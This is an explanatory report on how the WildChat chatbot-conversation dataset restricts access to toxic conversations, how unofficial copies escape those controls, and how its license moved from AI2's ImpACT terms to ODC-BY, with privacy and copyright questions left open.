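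Researchers who use the open version still have to clean it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) started from the non-toxic conversations and removed more of them using a list of toxic strings. It also searched for the names of four video-game characters to exclude the output of one very prolific user.

A narrower filter that withheld only what both classifiers flagged would let the team release many more harmless conversations, but the team's manual check suggests that most of the newly released messages would be toxic. The team could instead set a separate threshold for each category, for example a stricter one for sexual content than for insults. People with access to the full version can already do this, because the files include both classifiers' results for every message.

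### Who gets access

To get the full version, people must share their contact details and explain in detail why they need toxic data. A vague reason such as "for research purposes" is not enough. The card doesn't specify who decides, how long a decision takes or whether an applicant can appeal. Deshmukh and colleagues thank Deng for help with access, so Deng probably handles at least some requests.

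Asking applicants for their reasons is sensible because it keeps out people who are merely curious and makes developers less likely to train on the toxic conversations by accident. It does less to stop a dishonest applicant, who can easily make up a research project. It is also awkward for exploratory work, since researchers who haven't seen the data may struggle to explain exactly what they need from it. Written criteria and a second reviewer would make the decisions fairer but add work for a small academic team.

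The team had used a similar approach for jailbreaking prompts. The 2024 paper prints one in full and offers the others to people who can justify needing them for AI safety research. This can't have stopped many determined people from getting the prompts, since users had found them online.

### Copies outside Deng's control

Restricting the full version protects its contents only if datasets made from it are restricted too. The largest test case is the dataset introduced in *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025), for which more than 50 openly available models answered the prompts in WildChat. It has new chatbot replies but keeps the users' messages unchanged, including any sexual, hateful or personal content.

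Feuer and Hegde recognised the problem and wrote that they would follow the WildChat team in requiring approval before researchers could access the data, and would use the AI2 ImpACT license, which forbids certain uses. The files are publicly listed on Hugging Face under names that include "WildChat-1M-Full". Most contain between 983,000 and 990,000 conversations. If toxic conversations made up anything like 17% of the total, a version without them would be too small to have produced these files. It is unclear whether downloading them requires approval.

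Even if it does, the New York University group makes the decision, and someone Deng turned down could apply there instead. The group would also have to make any later deletions itself. Deng announced the removal of the "sexual/minors" conversations about eight months after most of the group's files were last updated, and it is unclear whether the group has removed any they contain.

Deshmukh and colleagues share their work more safely by releasing labels and identifiers but none of the users' text. Anyone who wants to read the prompts has to get them from the official dataset, so Deng's access rules still apply, and new readers can't get conversations that Deng deletes. But other researchers can't fully check the results unless Deng approves their request, and nobody new could check them if the official dataset went offline.

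## From the ImpACT license to an open license

Deng can choose who downloads the restricted conversations, but the license determines what people may do with WildChat afterwards. Zhao and colleagues released the dataset in May 2024 under the AI2 ImpACT licenses, which forbid certain uses. Researchers now list its license as ODC-BY, the Open Data Commons Attribution License, which allows almost any use as long as people give credit.

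### How the ImpACT licenses work

AI2 introduced the ImpACT licenses for datasets and models in 2023. According to the technology news site GeekWire, a group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists rates each release as low, medium or high risk, and the license terms depend on the rating. A dataset of health data, for example, might get a stricter license than one of public data because it could do more harm.

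At every level, people may use the data themselves and build derivatives from it. AI2 counts both a modified dataset and a model trained on the data as derivatives. The levels differ in what people may share:

- Low risk: the original dataset and any derivatives.
- Medium risk: derivatives, but not the original dataset.
- High risk: neither. AI2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) also leaves AI2 with the rights in any derivatives.

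All three levels ban the same uses. The list in AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) includes military weapons and surveillance, real-time biometric identification by police in public places, predicting who will commit a crime, and spreading machine-generated text without labelling it. Anyone who shares the data or a derivative must include these bans in an enforceable agreement with the next user.

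Before releasing a derivative, its makers must also tell AI2 what they intend it for, normally in a Derivative Impact Report, a short form that they then make public. AI2 relies on them to fill it in honestly. To encourage this, the license ends for anyone who sues another person over what that person's report reveals.

AI2 can end the license of anyone who seriously breaks its terms and doesn't fix the breach within 30 days of being notified. If they broke one of the use bans, AI2 may also post a public notice naming them. A notice costs much less than a lawsuit and could worry a university or a well-known company, but an anonymous developer has little reputation to lose.

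The list of bans doesn't mention identifying users, which is a serious gap for a collection of private conversations. A former partner could search for someone's chats without breaking the terms, even though a police force would break them by using the logs to predict crimes. Other licenses came closer to covering this. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, compared seven licenses with use restrictions and found a clause against using personal information to infer more about someone without their consent.

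### Which risk level applied

It is unclear which level AI2 gave WildChat, because the 2024 paper doesn't name one. The best clue is *WildBench* (2024), which describes the benchmark built from conversations the team held back from WildChat. AI2 gave that benchmark the low-risk license. But a benchmark of selected questions is much easier to check than a million conversations, so AI2 may have rated WildChat as higher risk. The high-risk level seems unlikely, since it would have stopped other researchers from publishing models trained on the data.

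The low-risk license allows people to upload the original dataset again if they pass on the terms, while the medium-risk license forbids it. Whether the copies that other people have posted are allowed therefore depends on which license applies.

### What ODC-BY covers

ODC-BY lets anyone copy, change and share a database, including for profit and in any field. Its publisher, Open Data Commons, distinguishes between the database, which is the collection including its structure and field names, and the contents, which are the individual items. If a database of photographs were released under ODC-BY, people could copy the collection but might still need copyright permission for each picture.

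ODC-BY covers the arrangement of a million conversations in the WildChat dataset, but not the copyright in the conversations themselves, such as in a short story that a user wrote in one. Open Data Commons suggests that publishers may want to add a separate license for a dataset's contents, but it is unclear whether WildChat has one for its conversations.

People who publish the database or a modified version have to keep it under ODC-BY, and they may not add restrictions. Something made from the data that isn't itself a database, such as an article, needs only a notice that credits the source and mentions the license.

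The ODC-BY license ends automatically for anyone who breaks its terms, though they can regain their rights by stopping the violation. Otherwise it is permanent, so AI2 could later release WildChat under stricter terms but could not revoke ODC-BY for people who already have the data and follow the license.

### One laboratory under both licenses

Suppose a laboratory removes spam and duplicates from WildChat, trains a chatbot on the rest, and publishes both the chatbot and the cleaned dataset.

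The low-risk ImpACT license allows this. The laboratory has to complete one report for the chatbot and another for the dataset, credit AI2, describe its changes and pass on the bans. If a company then used the chatbot to draft letters for customers, it would have to label them as machine-written. Many ordinary users would probably ignore that rule.

At medium risk, the laboratory could publish the same two things but not the original files. This is odd because the cleaned dataset might contain nearly all the same conversations. At high risk, it could publish neither.

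Even at low risk, it is unclear how far the bans apply to the chatbot. AI2 treats a trained model as a derivative in its summary, but tells readers to rely on the legal text, which defines derivatives by US copyright law. Whether a model is a derivative work of its training data is disputed. If it isn't, the laboratory still couldn't train a model for a banned purpose, but it might not have to impose the bans on the model's users.

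Under ODC-BY, the laboratory can publish both the cleaned dataset and the chatbot without filing reports or banning any uses. The dataset has to stay under ODC-BY, so the laboratory couldn't forbid recipients from identifying users even if it wanted to. The chatbot probably needs a credit at most. ODC-BY's examples of works made from a database are images, audiovisual material, text and sounds, and a model's weights don't fit easily among them.

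Researchers don't always follow these conditions closely. *WildReward* (2026) correctly gives WildChat's license as ODC-BY, then says that a dataset derived from it will be released under Apache 2.0, a license mainly for software. If the new dataset includes a substantial part of WildChat, ODC-BY doesn't appear to allow the change of license. The practical harm is small because Apache 2.0 is also permissive.

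### When the license changed

An online catalogue lists *WildChat* under ODC-BY, but its maintainers say that AI wrote some of their annotations and that they are still checking them. Research papers are better evidence of the license. Besides *WildReward*, they include *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026), which names WildChat-1M specifically, and *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (September 2026).

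It is unclear when the license changed. *WildFeedback*, first posted in August 2024, lists the license as ODC-BY, which would put the change within about three months of the release, but a later revision of the paper may have added this detail. Feuer and Hegde's choice of an ImpACT license in 2025 hints at a later change, though they may have relied on the 2024 WildChat paper.

It is also unclear whether ODC-BY applies to copies that people downloaded earlier. Under the ImpACT license, existing downloads keep their original terms when AI2 revises the license, but the text doesn't cover a switch to a different license. Downloading WildChat again would resolve this for most conversations, but not for the toxic ones, because the default files probably no longer include them.

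It is also unclear which license covers the restricted version. If it is ODC-BY alone, the license would let anyone Deng approves republish the toxic conversations, and only a separate agreement with Deng could prevent that.

### Why AI2 changed the license for Dolma

AI2 has publicly explained a similar change, but for Dolma, a huge collection of text for training its OLMo language models. It released Dolma in August 2023 under an ImpACT license. According to AI2's *Making a switch*, researchers then used Dolma in ways AI2 had not expected, such as predicting what data closed models had learned from and testing cheaper training methods. They told AI2 they needed a more flexible license.

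AI2 let people who already had Dolma use it under ODC-BY without downloading it again. It also told them they could choose their own license for derivatives. This is hard to reconcile with ODC-BY's rule for modified databases, although a publisher can always allow more than its license does. It is unclear whether AI2 gave either permission for WildChat.

On Hugging Face, Dolma user hac541309 had also asked, in *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc*, whether AI2 could redistribute Wikipedia's text under the medium-risk license, since Wikipedia requires people who reuse its text to share it on the same terms. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) write in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that the license change enabled AI2 to release its own OLMo models under Apache 2.0.

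These arguments apply only partly to WildChat. It too has had unexpected uses, including the literary research on story prompts, and with an open license those researchers don't have to work out whether a ban affects them. But people wrote most of Dolma's text for the public, while many WildChat users wrote about private matters. AI2's reasons for giving Dolma's users more freedom don't address that difference.

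### Do use restrictions work?

McDuff and colleagues make a good case for restrictions in their 2024 paper. A small research group usually can't afford to have lawyers draft a custom agreement, so it often has to choose between releasing its work without limits and keeping it private. A ready-made license that bans certain uses gives it a third option. Laws also take years to address new technology, while the people who built a system may already know where it is unsafe.

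Many developers have adopted such licenses. McDuff and colleagues found one common family of them on 24% of the licensed models on Hugging Face in January 2024. In their 2025 paper, the figure was 12.1% for licenses with use restrictions and 61.5% for open-source licenses. The number of restricted models nearly doubled in that time, but the number of unrestricted models grew much faster. Adoption is weak evidence of what developers prefer, because anyone who modifies a popular restricted model, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, has to keep its restrictions.

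There is much less evidence that people obey use restrictions. In the 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". Software can find copies of licensed code, but it can't easily tell what someone is using the code for. The same is true of data, and a model trained on WildChat may show no obvious sign of it. They also note that courts have not tested these clauses. McDuff and colleagues support use restrictions, so their admission is more convincing.

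The license's legal basis may also be weak. Lemley and Henderson (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that such licenses depend on copyright in the licensed material, and that AI output may have none. AI2 wrote neither the users' messages nor the chatbot's replies, so its copyright in WildChat probably covers only how it selected and arranged them. It could instead sue for breach of contract, but someone who got the data from an unofficial copy may never have agreed to a contract. ODC-BY has the same weakness, although people have less reason to break a license that requires only credit.

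A ban can still deter people without a lawsuit, because university researchers and company lawyers read licenses, and many will avoid a use that the license plainly forbids. But the ImpACT bans mostly concerned uses of WildChat that few people would have considered, such as weapons, so dropping them probably removed little protection for users. AI2 could have protected users better by replacing the bans with a short one on identifying people.

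### What neither license settles

Neither license gives anyone permission under privacy law. ODC-BY expressly excludes privacy and data protection rights. The low-risk ImpACT license requires people to obey the law and to cover AI2's costs if someone else brings a claim over their use of the data, which protects AI2 rather than the people in the logs. Deshmukh and colleagues report that the WildChat team has removed the conversations of some users who asked, but neither license requires people with older copies to delete them. A laboratory in Europe might still have to delete them under data protection law.

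Users' rights in their own writing are also unsettled. Someone who wrote a story in the chat probably owns the copyright in their part of it. Through the consent panel, users let the team publish the conversation, but they didn't clearly allow everyone else to reprint or sell the story. Users also pasted in articles and emails by other people, who hadn't consented. Copyright exceptions such as fair use will cover much research on this material, but they vary between countries.

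The chatbot's replies raise another problem because, under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, a customer owns the output but may not use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI's. The terms allow exceptions for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and for classifiers that the customer doesn't distribute. OpenAI kept the ban in its May 2025 services agreement, but it is unclear which version of the terms applied when the team collected WildChat.

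AI2 itself risked breaking this rule, because it trained WildLlama on the replies. AI2 asks on its project page that people use the model only for academic and exploratory purposes. This limit makes it harder to argue that WildLlama competes with ChatGPT, although AI2 gives safe use as the reason for it.

Someone who only downloads WildChat is in a stronger position. Lemley and Henderson point out that once a customer posts output online, other people can train on it without having accepted OpenAI's terms. Even a laboratory with its own OpenAI account could argue that the ban covers only replies to its own prompts. But ODC-BY doesn't settle whether a company may use the data to build a commercial rival to ChatGPT, because AI2 can't license rights that belong to OpenAI.
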